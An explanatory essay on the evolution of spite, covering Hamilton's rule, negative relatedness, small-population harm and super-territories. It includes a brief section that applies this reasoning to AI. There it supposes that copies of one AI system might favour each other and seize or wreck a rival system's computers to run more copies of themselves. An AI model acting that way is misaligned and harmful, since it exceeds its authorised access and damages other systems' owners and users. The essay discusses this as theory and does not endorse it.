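# Negative relatedness and the evolution of spite toward rival lineages, including self-copying AI

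## Costly harm as an evolutionary puzzle

In evolutionary biology, spite is an act that lowers the lifetime fitness of both the individual performing it (the actor) and the individual harmed by it (the recipient). The definition does not involve feelings, so a bacterium can be spiteful in this sense. In the 1960s the British biologist W. D. Hamilton built a theory to explain self-sacrifice. Some years later, biologists found that the same theory, with its signs reversed, allowed for self-sacrifice that harms others.

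Costly harm, which lowers the fitness of both the attacker and the victim, seems like something natural selection should remove. Fitness here means the number of an individual's offspring, or copies, that survive to compete in the next generation. Suppose each member of a large population would normally leave ten. One of them attacks a neighbour, which reduces the attacker's offspring to nine and the neighbour's to seven. The attacker leaves more offspring than its victim but fewer than the rest of the population, who still leave ten, or slightly more because the victim's missing offspring have left some room. An inherited tendency to attack should therefore become less common.

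Much the same objection once applied to self-sacrifice. Hamilton (1964) began *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* by observing that almost no mathematical models of selection allowed for the evolution of a trait that on average harms its bearers. The models could account for parental care, because a parent's sacrifices go to its own offspring, but not for the sterile workers of ant and bee colonies, which spend their lives raising the offspring of others.

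### Four kinds of social act

Biologists call an act social when it changes the fitness of both the actor and another individual. Each effect can be a gain or a loss, which gives four combinations.

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| Actor loses | Altruism | Spite |

Hamilton named selfishness and altruism in 1964 and spite in 1970. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) proposed the label "mutual benefit" in *Social semantics* because the older candidates, "cooperation" and "mutualism", already had other uses.

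Two conventions in the table matter for spite. West and colleagues count effects over the whole lifetime, so an act that reduces the actor's reproduction now but makes up the loss next season is not a sacrifice. They also count the absolute number of surviving offspring rather than the actor's success relative to its opponent. The attacker in the example above gained on its victim, but it left nine offspring when it could have left ten, so it belongs in the bottom row.

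Biologists define spite, like altruism, by an act's consequences for reproduction, not by the actor's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains this for altruism, noting that some of the best examples come from insects, which presumably intend nothing. People do sometimes hurt others at their own expense because they want to see them hurt. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* distinguishes this psychological spite from evolutionary spite, and a creature could have either without the other.

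Researchers define spite differently, and some disputes about whether it exists are disputes about the word. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, include harm that involves no loss to the actor, so sterile insect workers can qualify even though they have no offspring to lose. The stricter definition requires a real loss. Others call an act spiteful only if it reduces both parties' chances of passing on their genes by any route, including through relatives. Foster and colleagues point out that selection never favours spite of that sort, so this definition rules out adaptive spite without any evidence from animals.

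### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's explanation of altruism starts from the gene rather than the animal. A gene that makes its bearer help a relative may lose copies through the bearer but gain them through the relative, because the relative may carry the same gene. The gene spreads if it gains more copies than it loses.

Hamilton defined inclusive fitness as the number of offspring an individual produces, after removing the effects of help or harm from its neighbours, plus the individual's own effects on its neighbours' offspring. Each of those effects is multiplied by a fraction that reflects how closely the neighbour is related to the individual. Hamilton used a fraction of one for members of the same clone, one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings, one-eighth for cousins, and zero for anyone whose relationship is negligible. A sister's offspring therefore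 add to an animal's inclusive fitness only if they result from the animal's own behaviour.

For a single act the calculation shrinks to what biologists now call Hamilton's rule. Selection favours a social trait when

−C + RB > 0,

where C is the actor's total fitness cost, B is the effect on the recipient's fitness, and R is the relatedness between them.

Full siblings have an R of one-half, meaning that a gene picked from one has an even chance of being present in the other as a copy from the same parent. If one sibling gives up one offspring and the other raises three more as a result, C is 1, B is 3, and the sum is −1 + ½ × 3 = +0.5, so the trait spreads. If the other raises only one and a half more, the sum is −0.25 and the trait declines. The break-even point between full siblings is two offspring gained for each one lost, hence Hamilton's remark that the organisms in his model would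 die for more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins, but never for one person. Within a clone, R is one, so the trait spreads whenever the other's gain exceeds the actor's loss.

Now let the act do damage. Write h for the harm, the fitness that the victim loses, so that B = −h. The rule becomes

−C − Rh > 0.

C and h are both positive. If R is also positive, both terms are negative, and the harm to a relative adds to the actor's loss. If R is zero, the second term vanishes and the actor still loses C. The sum is positive only if R is negative enough to be below −C/h.

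With the figures from the sibling example, a cost of one and a harm of three, the sum is −2.5 when the victim is a full sibling and −1 when R is zero. At R = −½ it is +0.5, the same as the altruist's sum for helping. Frank (1995) explains in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* that multiplying a negative relatedness by a negative benefit gives a positive number, which can outweigh the cost.

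R can be negative if relatedness is a comparison rather than a measure of shared ancestry, which cannot fall below zero. Roughly, R is negative when the victim is less likely to carry the actor's gene than the competitors it is compared with. When such a victim loses offspring, carriers of the gene take a disproportionate share of the vacant places. This did not happen in the example of the attacker and its neighbour, because the bystanders who filled the places were no more likely than the victim to share the attacker's gene.

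### How Hamilton came to spite

In 1964 Hamilton did not think costly harm could evolve. His paper contains a version of the four-way table, with "Counter-selected" in the cell where both parties lose. This was correct given his measure of relatedness, the expected fraction of genes that two individuals share by descent, which cannot be negative. He did notice that when a trait consists in taking from others, selection should direct the taking at the most distant relatives. But under his measure, the losses of the most distant relatives had zero weight, so they could not make up for a loss to the actor.

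George Price, an American chemist, read Hamilton's paper in London. *Death of an Altruist* (Schwartz 2000) uses the two men's letters to reconstruct what happened next. Price wrote to Hamilton in March 1968 to ask for a reprint, because he found the mathematics difficult, and that summer he derived Hamilton's main result in a new and much simpler way. His equation describes the change in a gene's frequency using a covariance, which measures whether individuals that carry the gene tend to have more offspring. Price also saw that in a finite population one individual could share fewer genes with another than with the group on average, which would make their relatedness negative. Selection might then favor an animal that harmed itself in order to harm the other more.

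Price and Hamilton coordinated their submissions to *Nature* to get the work into print. Price submitted his paper first, and Hamilton followed a week later with one that relied on Price's method. The journal returned Price's paper without sending it to reviewers and accepted Hamilton's. Hamilton then withdrew his, saying he could not decently publish results before the method behind them had appeared. *Nature* reconsidered, and both papers came out in 1970.

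It is unclear who thought of spite first. In a passage Frank quotes from the 1970 paper, Hamilton recalls that spite had not seemed possible earlier, and credits Price with reaching the new conclusion independently. Foster and colleagues write that Hamilton reached it after discussions with Price, while Schwartz gives Price the larger role. The change in the theory is better documented. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, describes how Hamilton used Price's equation to redefine relatedness as a regression coefficient, a number that converts the actor's departure from the population's average gene frequency into the recipient's. When two individuals depart from the average in the same direction, the usual reason is common descent. But the rule works whatever the reason, and equally well when they depart in opposite directions.

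Hamilton found that spite was possible but did not expect much of it. According to Foster and colleagues, he thought the requirements were too restrictive: negative relatedness, an accurate way of telling kin from others, and little or no loss of fitness to the actor. Under the inequality, if R is −0.01, the victim must lose more than a hundred offspring for each one the actor gives up, so the actor can afford to lose very little. R should be close to zero when an animal simply spares its kin and attacks the rest, because the rest make up nearly the whole population, and their average relatedness to the actor is therefore very close to the population's.

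Hamilton also examined the likely examples of spite and found ordinary selfishness in them. Male bowerbirds wreck the bowers that other males build to attract females, which leaves the wrecker with fewer rivals. Larvae of the mosquito *Toxorhynchites* kill the larvae around them shortly before pupating but do not eat them. This protects the killers when they become pupae, because pupae are helpless and their neighbours would eat them.

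For a long time, the evidence supported Hamilton's caution. In 1994 Laurent Keller and co-workers reviewed the proposed cases and concluded that biologists had yet to find a spiteful animal. Foster and colleagues answered with examples from social insects, and by 2010 West and Gardner, in *Altruism, Spite, and Greenbeards*, listed the existence of spite in nature among the debates that recent work had resolved. The study of spite in an online game still describes evolved examples as extraordinarily rare, partly because a later benefit to the actor is hard to rule out, and partly because harming outsiders is seldom the best way to help one's relatives.

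### The question about AI

The same reasoning has entered arguments about artificial intelligence. A current AI system is stored as a large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run as many identical copies as their hardware allows. The copies resemble members of a clone, for which Hamilton's fraction is one, and a system that another company trained separately then looks like a rival clone. Some writers on AI risk, including Dan Hendrycks, expect natural selection to act on AI systems. One might then infer from the likeness to clones that copies of one system will favour each other and be hostile to other systems. Whether this is right depends on which kind of hostility is meant and on conditions that biologists have stated fairly exactly.

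The weakest claim is that selection produces indifference to outsiders. When R is zero, the outsider's gains and losses drop out of Hamilton's rule, so selection favours neither helping nor harming it if doing so reduces the actor's own fitness. Indifference is enough to produce much of what people fear from favouritism, since a lineage of copies that helped its own members and gave no weight to anyone else would treat outsiders badly without being spiteful.

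Harm that benefits the actor is selfish rather than spiteful. Where R is zero, selection favours such harm however small the gain and however large the damage. In Hamilton's model, full siblings rob each other only if the robber can use at least half of what it takes, whereas distant relatives may do so even if nearly all of it is wasted. An AI lineage that seized a rival's computers and ran more copies of itself on them would be doing selfish harm. So would one that wrecked the computers, if this won it enough of the rival's customers to end up with more copies than before. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that even some published models of spite describe selfish harm, because weaker competition afterwards makes up for the actor's initial loss.

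Of these claims, only the claim of harm at a net cost requires a negative R. Harm has a net cost when the actor leaves fewer surviving copies of itself over its whole existence, including any later advantage from the harm, than if it had left the rival alone. Selection can favour this only if the rival's loss makes enough room for others that carry the actor's trait to make up for the copies the actor lost. A record of one AI system sabotaging another would show that this had happened only if it also showed how many copies the saboteur lost through the sabotage, whether it later regained any, and which systems took the places the victim lost.

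## What negative relatedness means

R is based on the probability that the recipient carries the actor's version of a gene, minus the probability that an average competitor does. This difference can be negative even for two animals that share ancestors.

### The formula

Write Q for genetic similarity, the probability that actor and recipient carry identical copies of the gene in question. Write Q̄ for the actor's average similarity to the members of some reference population, counting the actor itself. Hamilton's 1970 measure, in the notation of Patel and colleagues, is

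R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄).

R is the amount by which the recipient's similarity to the actor exceeds the population average, divided by the amount by which the actor's similarity to itself, which is one, exceeds that average. The actor therefore has an R of one to itself, and an average member of the population has an R of zero.

Suppose Q̄ is 0.2. A recipient with a Q of 0.6 then has an R of 0.4/0.8, or +0.5, and a recipient that certainly lacks the gene has an R of −0.2/0.8, or −0.25. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* (Krupp and Maciejewski, 2022) compares this second case with one in which the actor lives among close kin and Q̄ is 0.8. The recipient still lacks the gene, but its R is now −0.8/0.2, or −4. R never exceeds one, because no recipient can be more similar to the actor than the actor is to itself. It has no lower limit, because the denominator shrinks towards zero as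 the average similarity rises.

The regression that Hamilton adopted in 1970 gives the same number. Each individual scores one if it carries the gene and zero if it does not, so the average score is the frequency of the gene. If the frequency is 0.2, a carrier is 0.8 above the average and a non-carrier is 0.2 below it. Dividing the non-carrier's departure by the carrier's gives −0.2/0.8, or −0.25. Gardner (2004) argues in *Developments in the theory of social evolution* that spite was long neglected partly because of a belief that relatedness is a probability, which cannot be negative.

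Departures from the average matter because a gene becomes more common when its carriers reproduce more than non-carriers do. Suppose five of ten competitors carry the gene. If one non-carrier fails to reproduce, carriers make up five of the remaining nine, or 56%. If one carrier fails instead, carriers make up four of nine, or 44%. If the competitor that fails is chosen at random, the expected frequency stays at 50%, so harm to an average competitor has no weight in Hamilton's rule.

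Biologists still disagree about how widely Hamilton's rule applies. According to *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, views range from the rule almost never holding to inclusive fitness being as general as the genetic theory of natural selection itself. The case for generality rests on derivations from 1970 onwards, not on Hamilton's original one. When Patel and colleagues add up gains and losses, they simplify by assuming that the trait changes fitness only slightly and that the effects of genes add together. With only two clones, one can check the answer by counting places.

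### Two clones

R always averages to zero over the whole reference population, because the average of Q is Q̄ by definition and the average of the numerator is therefore Q̄ − Q̄. If some members have a positive R, others must have a negative one.

Gardner and West (2010), in *Greenbeards*, use this to find the value for a population with two types. Suppose a large population consists of two clones. The actor's lineage makes up a share p of it, and only that lineage carries a gene for harming. The actor has an R of one to every member of its own lineage, and the average must be zero, so

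p × 1 + (1 − p) × R = 0,

which gives R = −p/(1 − p) for a member of the rival clone. The formula gives the same answer directly, because a rival's Q is zero and the actor's average similarity to the population is p.

| Actor's lineage share (p) | R to own lineage | R to the rival lineage | Places the lineage gains when a rival loses one | Places the lineage loses when the actor gives up one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
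| 0.1 | 1 | −0.11 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The last two columns show why the values differ so much, assuming that survivors fill each vacated place in proportion to their numbers. When a member of a lineage with a tenth of the population destroys a rival's offspring, nine-tenths of the vacancy goes to other rivals, so the rival lineage recovers most of its loss. A lineage with nine-tenths of the population would instead gain nine-tenths of the vacancy.

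The loss from giving up an offspring also differs between the lineages. When a member of the rare lineage gives up one of its own, its lineage recovers only a tenth of the place. The common lineage recovers nine-tenths, so it loses very little. The size of R is the ratio of the two columns, which is 0.1/0.9 for the rare lineage and 0.9/0.1 for the common one.

This means that a new harming gene in a large, mixed population gains almost nothing from harming its rivals, because its relatedness to them approaches zero as p does. R falls without limit as p approaches one, but by then few rivals remain to harm.

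Q̄ here is the actor's own average similarity to the population, but some versions of the formula use the similarity between two random members instead. The two values agree when all the lineages are the same size, but not in the table. If the actor's lineage has a share of 0.1, two random members match with probability 0.82, mostly because both belong to the rival clone. Using 0.82 in the formula would give an R of about −4.6 instead of the correct −0.11.

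### Washburn's fallacy

The American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn objected that members of a species share more than 99% of their genes. If shared genes were a reason to help, he argued, selection should favour helping everyone. Dawkins (1979), in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*, put this argument on his list of errors. (Kin selection is the usual name for selection that acts through effects on relatives.)

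Dawkins imagined a population of animals that help everybody, and added a few that help only their close relatives. The residents help both types, but the newcomers' help goes disproportionately to other newcomers. The newcomers therefore spread, even though they share nearly all their genes with the residents.

The subtraction in R answers the objection in the same way, by removing the similarity that everyone shares. Suppose two strangers match at 99% of their genes and two siblings at 99.5%. Measured against an average of 0.99, a stranger's R is zero and a sibling's is 0.005/0.01, or one-half, which is Hamilton's original fraction. A reward scheme for AI agents that used raw similarity instead of R would omit this subtraction.

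Two individuals can be negatively related even if they share nearly all their genes, and to suppose otherwise is the same fallacy applied to spite. If a recipient matched the actor at 98.5% of its genes in a population where the average was 99%, R would be −0.5.

Some people reply to Washburn that only copies from a recent common ancestor count. Dawkins did not accept this, because selection cannot distinguish those copies from other identical ones.

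### Strangers and fellow carriers

In a large mixed population, a random stranger's R is about zero, so being unrelated does not by itself make someone a meaningfully negative relation. For example, if an animal has ten full siblings in a population of a million, its positive relatedness adds up to six: one for itself and a half for each sibling. Relatedness sums to zero across the population, so everyone else's R averages about −0.000006.

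A carrier of the gene is negatively related to a stranger it knows to lack the gene, even in a mixed population where individuals meet at random. Average relatedness between those who meet in such a population is zero, and the biologist David Queller once concluded that Hamilton's rule could not account for genes whose carriers recognise one another. Gardner and West reply that the average should cover only the individuals who receive the act. If carriers harm only non-carriers, the relevant relatedness is −p/(1 − p), where p is the gene's frequency in the population.

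Suppose a rival lineage carries the same gene for harming. Its members have an R of one to the actor at that gene, so attacking them destroys copies of the gene. For example, suppose lineages A and B each make up 30% of the population and carry the gene, while lineage C makes up the other 40% and lacks it. The gene's frequency is then 0.6. For an actor in A, R is +1 to members of B and −0.6/0.4, or −1.5, to members of C. If the actor attacks outsiders without distinguishing B from C, its average relatedness to its victims is only −0.43, the same value that −p/(1 − p) gives when p is A's own share of 30%. The average reaches −1.5 only if the actor can spare B and attack only C.

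Some bacteria do this without recognising other cells. They release toxins that kill other members of their species, and the toxin gene sits next to a gene for immunity to it. As Gardner and West explain, this close linkage protects the producer's clone-mates. It would also protect any strain that carried the same pair of genes, even if the rest of its genome differed. A strain with a different toxin and a different immunity gene would still be killed, because R depends on sharing the same gene, not on producing a toxin. Gardner and West calculate only the case of one such type against non-carriers and leave the case of several competing types for future work.

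If every competitor carries the harming gene, Q̄ is one and the formula divides by zero. In that case the competitors do not vary at this gene, so selection among them cannot change its frequency.

### One gene or the whole genome

In 1964, Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its bearers a visible mark and makes them help others with that mark. He showed that selection could favour the gene even if its bearers had no other genes in common.

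Relatives usually resemble each other across the whole genome, because any of their genes may have come from the same ancestor. Overall resemblance is therefore a fair guide to whether a relative carries the gene for a particular behaviour, but it fails when that gene has a different history from the rest of the genome. For example, two bacteria could match everywhere except at the gene for harming, where one has lost its working copy. That bacterium is a negative relation to the one that still has the gene. Two strains that differ almost everywhere can be positive relations if both carry it.

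The distinction seldom matters within a clone, because all the genes are inherited together. It matters when a mutation changes one gene or when a gene moves from one lineage to another. Either event could reverse the sign of R while barely changing the total number of differences between the two lineages.

### The reference population

It is not yet settled which population should supply Q̄, and the choice can turn positive relatedness negative. Gardner's thesis has an example from the social insects. In many colonies of ants, bees and wasps, workers cannot mate but can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat these eggs, a behaviour biologists call worker policing.

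Suppose a worker's similarity to a son of the queen is one-quarter and her similarity to another worker's son is one-eighth, which is roughly the case when the queen has mated with many males. Her average similarity to the whole species is close to zero, so the other worker's son has an R of about +0.125. By that measure he is a relative, and a worker who lowers her own fitness to eat him seems to be making a mistake.

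But the eggs compete for food and care inside the colony. If half the male eggs there come from the queen and half from workers, their average similarity to the worker is 0.1875. The other worker's son, at 0.125, is below that average, so his R is (0.125 − 0.1875)/(1 − 0.1875), or about −0.08. R differs between the two calculations only because the egg is compared with a different group.

The colony is the right reference population because its other brood get the food that the eaten egg would have used. If the food went to eggs across the whole species, the first calculation would be right. Biologists therefore have to find out who takes the victim's place, rather than pick whichever population makes an act look spiteful. Gardner quotes Queller's remark that a relatedness corrected for competition is "also a statement about who their competitors are".

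Competition is often partly local and partly wider, in which case the reference population is a mixture of the group and the wider population. For a clone that makes up half of its group, R to the rest of the group is −1 if all competition takes place within the group. For the same group, Gardner's formula gives an R of about −0.33 if half of the competition is local, and zero if none is and the wider population is very large.

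Even when the competitors are known, R can be negative or positive depending on which group is measured against which. Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter, in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*, divide everyone except the actor into a class that is more similar to it and a class that is less similar. The less similar class has a negative R when measured against the more similar one, and the more similar class has a positive R when measured against the less similar one. They call the choice between these descriptions a matter of taste, because both predict the same direction of selection.

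In an example adapted from theirs, two grey adults and two white ones would each normally produce two young. If a grey adult gives up one of its young to stop a white adult from breeding, three of the five young are grey. If it instead gives up one so that the other grey adult can raise five, six of the ten young are grey. The grey share is 60% in both cases, so if only four of the young can survive to breed, the harmful act and the helpful one have the same effect on the next generation.

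Whether the actor belongs in the reference population is not a matter of taste. Patel and colleagues show that selection goes in the same direction either way, but that the value of R can differ. In a population of millions this hardly matters, because one individual barely changes the average. In a group of five, the actor is a fifth of its own reference population, and its similarity to itself makes every other member negatively related to it, even when all five are equally similar to one another.

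## Small populations: is the harm spiteful or selfish?

When the actor counts as part of a small reference population, everyone else in that population is negatively related to it. Hamilton inferred in 1970 that an individual in such a population might gain by harming others at random, without telling kin from strangers. Several later models gave the same result, and the modellers called the harm spite. Patel and colleagues accept that such harm can evolve but classify it as selfish.

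### The classic prediction

Suppose an actor belongs to a population of N members and is equally similar to all the others. The others' R values must sum to −1 to offset the actor's own R of one, so each of them has an R of −1/(N − 1).

Write c for what the actor gives up immediately, leaving out anything it later regains because competition has weakened. This is different from C, the total cost over a lifetime. If h is the total harm to others, Hamilton's rule becomes

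−c + h/(N − 1) > 0,

so selection favours random harm when h exceeds (N − 1)c. With N = 5, R is −¼ and the actor must destroy more than four offspring for each one it gives up. With N = 1,001, R is −0.001 and it must destroy more than a thousand.

Counting offspring gives the same thresholds. Suppose each of 1,001 individuals produces ten offspring, which then compete on equal terms for a fixed number of places. An attacker that gives up one of its ten must destroy all the offspring of a hundred neighbours to break even. It then has nine of the remaining 9,009 offspring, which is one in 1,001, the share it started with. In a group of three, an attacker that gives up one offspring to destroy three of a neighbour's increases its share from a third to nine of the remaining 26, which is slightly more than a third.

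The best-known application is to territories. Verner suggested in 1977 that an animal might defend more land than it needs because the excess keeps others from breeding. Two years later Knowlton and Parker analysed these "super-territories" mathematically and described them as indiscriminate spite. The owner has fewer young because it spends effort defending land it does not need, and its neighbours have fewer because they cannot find a place to breed. The spite is indiscriminate because the owner excludes whoever lives nearby, without having to recognise them.

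### Who takes the vacated places

To classify such acts, Patel and colleagues distinguish the actor from the primary recipients, which it harms, and from the secondary recipients, which are unharmed and gain from the reduced competition.

In a hypothetical group of five, each member produces ten offspring, but only 20 of the 50 can survive. One member gives up one of its own offspring and destroys six of a neighbour's.

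| | Offspring left after the attack | Survivors without the attack | Survivors with the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 9 | 4 | 4.19 | +0.19 |
| Victim | 4 | 4 | 1.86 | −2.14 |
| Three bystanders together | 30 | 12 | 13.95 | +1.95 |

The attacker produces fewer offspring than before, but more of them survive, so the attack is selfish. Each bystander gains about 0.65, more than three times the attacker's gain, because its offspring also fill the vacant places but it doesn't produce fewer of them. The gene for attacking still spreads because the attacker ends up above the average of four.

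The changes in the last column add up to zero because the number of places is fixed. If B₁ is the effect on the primary recipients and B₂ the effect on the secondary recipients, then

−C + B₁ + B₂ = 0.

Note that −C is +0.19 here, so the attacker's total cost is negative. To find out whether the gene spreads, Patel and colleagues weight each effect by the probability that the individuals concerned carry the same gene as the actor. With Q₁ for the primary recipients, Q₂ for the secondary recipients and one for the actor itself, selection favours the harm when

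−C + B₁Q₁ + B₂Q₂ > 0.

The zero-sum condition means that B₂ equals C − B₁. Substituting this and dividing by 1 − Q₂ gives Hamilton's rule in its usual form:

−C + R₁B₁ > 0, where R₁ = (Q₁ − Q₂)/(1 − Q₂).

R₁ has the same structure as the earlier formula for R, but it leaves the actor out and compares the victims with the bystanders who gain from the harm. If the actor picks its victims at random, they are on average exactly as similar to it as the bystanders are. Q₁ then equals Q₂, R₁ is zero, and the harm to the victims drops out of the rule. The rule then requires only that −C be positive, meaning that the actor's own fitness must rise.

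The version with −1/(N − 1) predicts the same direction of selection, but its negative relatedness stands in for the attacker's own share of the reduced competition. The attack removes c + h offspring from the competition, and the attacker, as one of N competitors, gets about 1/N of the room they leave. It gains overall if (c + h)/N is greater than c, which rearranges to h > (N − 1)c. This is the classic threshold, derived without using relatedness. In the group of five, the attack removes seven offspring, and a fifth of their room is worth 1.4 offspring to an attacker that gave up one.

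The threshold also rules out random harm by an attacker that gives up all its reproduction, since it has no offspring to benefit from the reduced competition. In the group of five, it would have to destroy more than 40 offspring to make up for losing its own ten, but its four neighbours have only 40 between them.

### What targeting adds

True spite can evolve in the same group of five if the attacker chooses its victim. Suppose one of the four neighbours is the attacker's clone-mate and the other three lack the gene for attacking. The attacker now gives up more offspring than before (three), and the victim loses all ten of its own.

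After the attack, 37 offspring compete for the 20 places. About 3.8 of the attacker's seven offspring survive, fewer than the four it would have had without attacking, so it loses fitness even after gaining a share of the vacant places. Its clone-mate's survivors rise from four to 5.4. If the attacker strikes only those without the gene, the two carriers together leave 9.2 survivors instead of eight, and the gene spreads. R₁ is −½ here because none of the victims carries the gene, while one of the three bystanders does.

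If the attacker instead strikes at random, it hits its clone-mate a quarter of the time, and the two carriers leave only about 7.8 survivors on average. The attack does the same damage and lowers the attacker's own fitness by the same amount, but the gene now declines.

Small groups therefore favour harm whether it is called spiteful or selfish, though only harm that benefits the attacker can be indiscriminate. Male fig wasps, for example, fight over the females inside a single fig, and Patel and colleagues note that the fighting intensifies sharply as the number of males in the fig falls. Some biologists have called these fights spiteful. Unless the males spare their relatives, extreme selfishness is the better description, because a male with few rivals gets a large part of the benefit when one of them dies.

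### Super-territories revisited

Patel and colleagues rebuilt Knowlton and Parker's model to see where the benefit of a super-territory goes. In the model, a population of N individuals is divided into separate groups, and each individual inherits a tendency to claim a certain amount of land. In the appendix, they write the output of an individual that claims x units as 1 − ax, where a tiny claim would give an output of one, so a is the fraction of its possible offspring that an individual loses for each extra unit of land. Extra land leaves less room for others in the group, and so reduces the number of rival offspring, but it does not help the owner to breed.

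Selection pushes the size of the claim towards

z* = 1/(aN).

If an individual gives up 5% of its possible offspring for each unit it claims, a is 0.05, and the stable claim is two units in a population of ten but only 0.2 units in a population of a hundred. Putting z* into the cost formula gives an output of 1 − 1/N, so each individual sacrifices a tenth of its possible offspring to keep others out in the population of ten, but only a hundredth in the population of a hundred.

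The new analysis predicts the same territory size, z*, that Parker and Knowlton calculated in 1980, but explains it differently. An owner harms members of its own group, who are at least as similar to it as the members of other groups who benefit. R₁ is therefore zero or positive, so the territory cannot be spiteful. When all offspring scatter across the population, the owner's gain from weaker competition exactly equals its loss at z*. Below z*, the gain exceeds the loss, so larger claims spread.

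If some offspring stay at home, members of a group become relatives, which ought to restrain the owners. But these offspring also compete more with one another, which increases the benefit of removing rivals. The two effects cancel exactly, so z* does not depend on the proportion of offspring that leave.

### Classifying by immediate effects

Krupp, in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*, defends a different classification. In a population of fixed size, an act's effects add up to zero, so the total cannot show whether the act is helpful or harmful. Considering the actor separately shows whether the act is a sacrifice, but the effects on everyone else still include both gains and losses. To tell help from harm, biologists must distinguish the individuals that an act affects directly from those affected by the resulting change in competition.

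Krupp classifies behaviour only by its immediate effects on the actor and the primary recipients, so an individual that loses offspring by holding a super-territory is spiteful, even if weaker competition later makes up the loss. He argues that adaptations are suited to the direct interaction. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, for example, releases one kind of molecule that gathers iron for its neighbours and another that poisons them. Either can end up helping some cells at the expense of others, but a biologist studying what the molecules are for will want to distinguish feeding from poisoning.

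This is a good reason to track immediate effects, as Patel and colleagues also do, but a weaker reason to use them to decide whether the actor made a sacrifice. Krupp adds that immediate effects have the same sign as total effects and are easier to measure. But the signs can differ in small groups. The attacker in the table lost one offspring immediately and still finished with more survivors.

Patel and colleagues reply that counting total effects separates two processes with different requirements. Selfish harm spreads through the actor's own gain, whereas spiteful harm spreads through gains to others who carry the gene, so the actor has to direct it at individuals less likely to carry that gene. Classifying super-territories as spite would lose this distinction. On the lifetime count, super-territories are selfish, but the disagreement is about words, since both sides would predict territories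 of the same size.

The classification can also change while the behaviour stays the same. Lehmann and colleagues model a population of many groups in which young animals attack immigrants and spare those born in their own group. They count the survivors left by the attackers' parent, because the parent's gene causes the attacks. In one of their examples each group has five parents, and the cost of attacking is 15% of the damage it does. Their equations then give three outcomes:

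- If fewer than about 19% of the young migrate, the parent leaves more survivors than before, and the harm is selfish.
- Between about 19% and 35%, the parent leaves fewer survivors, but its relatives in the group gain enough for the trait to spread, and the harm is spiteful.
- Above about 35%, selection removes the trait.

Migration matters because young that leave home cannot use the places their attacks opened. An observer who saw only the attacks could not tell selfish groups from spiteful ones. The spiteful range exists only because the young in this model can identify immigrants.

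### Harm to later generations

One recent model predicts that organisms can evolve to harm others in ways that lower their own fitness, even without recognizing their victims. Mullon, Peña and Lehmann (2024), in *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, consider organisms that can release a lasting resource or poison, which can drift to other places before it decays. In the main version, all adults die after breeding, and the substance affects only later generations. The harm is called "posthumous spite" because releasing the poison lowers the producer's fitness and the producer dies before the poison harms anyone.

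Among individuals alive at the same time, relatedness in this model is −1/(DN − 1), where D is the number of habitat patches and N is now the number of adults in each. This is the classic value for a population of DN individuals. For later generations, relatedness depends on where the actor's descendants are likely to live. It is positive where they are more common than if they were spread evenly, and negative where they are less common. Selection then favours a poison that usually ends up where the producer's descendants are scarce.

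One set of simulations had 169 patches on a grid, each with 50 adults. About 30% of the young left home, travelling only a patch or two on average, while the poison always moved and travelled about eight patches. Under these conditions, harmful production evolved to close to the level the equations predicted. Mullon and colleagues found that rapid decay of the poison and frequent movement of both organisms and poison also favour harm. Where organisms and the substance stay close to home, selection favours helping instead, because the substance affects the producer's own descendants.

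The producer cannot regain its loss. Patel and colleagues count an individual's offspring that reach adulthood, and the producer's count is final before the poison acts. The harm is therefore spite even by their strict definition, so the disagreement is about what evolves as well as what to call it. Their proof that random harm must be selfish applies to actors, victims and bystanders who compete for places in the same next generation, so it does not cover posthumous harm.

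The organism in the 2024 model cannot recognize its victims, but the poison travels far enough that they are less similar to the organism than average. The drifting poison counts as kin discrimination if the term covers any mechanism that directs harm according to similarity. If the term requires recognition, then spite can evolve without kin discrimination. Under either definition, Q₁ has to be lower than Q₂.

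It is unclear how often this happens in nature. With 169 patches of 50 adults, relatedness to individuals in patches where the actor has no descendants is only about −0.00012. Harm can still evolve at this value because, in the model, producing the first small amount of poison barely reduces the actor's fitness, and the loss rises steeply only at higher levels. Harm would evolve much less easily in an organism that had to lose substantial fitness before it could produce any poison.

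### Do spiteful populations last?

Hamilton did not think harm in very small populations mattered much for evolution. He wrote in 1971 that a population small enough for selection to favor random harm is already in danger, and that a spiteful mutation would probably drive it extinct. He compared the process to "a final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree". Harmful traits could therefore evolve repeatedly and still be rare among the surviving populations that biologists find.

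Smead and Forber (2019), in *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations*, tested this remark with computer simulations. Individuals meet in pairs, and each can give up c to take b away from the other. Since no individual meets itself, a harmer faces one fewer harmer than a non-harmer does. This advantage exceeds c when N is less than b/c + 1, which is the classic threshold with b as the harm. Smead and Forber call this spite because harming always lowers the actor's payoff. Patel and colleagues list their earlier work among the models that mistake selfish harm for spite, but the population dynamics are the same under either label.

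In the simulations, an individual's payoff raises its chance of reproducing above a baseline of 0.1. Its chance of dying is the population size divided by the carrying capacity, which represents how many individuals the environment can support. With b = 0.7 and c = 0.01, random harm is advantageous in populations smaller than 71. If the carrying capacity is 200, births and deaths balance at about 162 individuals when nobody harms anyone, but at about 20 when everybody does. Individuals that harm others therefore have trouble invading a large peaceful population, but once they have taken over, the population is small enough for them to persist.

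The runs began with between one and ten individuals of each type, which gave harm a chance to spread. At a carrying capacity of 200 and with low costs, the harmful type often took over and persisted for the full 10,000 generations. At 400, the peaceful type usually won. At 100, spiteful populations tended to die out, as expected when only about ten individuals remain and a short run of bad luck can kill them all. Hamilton was right about the smallest populations, but random harm can last in somewhat larger ones.

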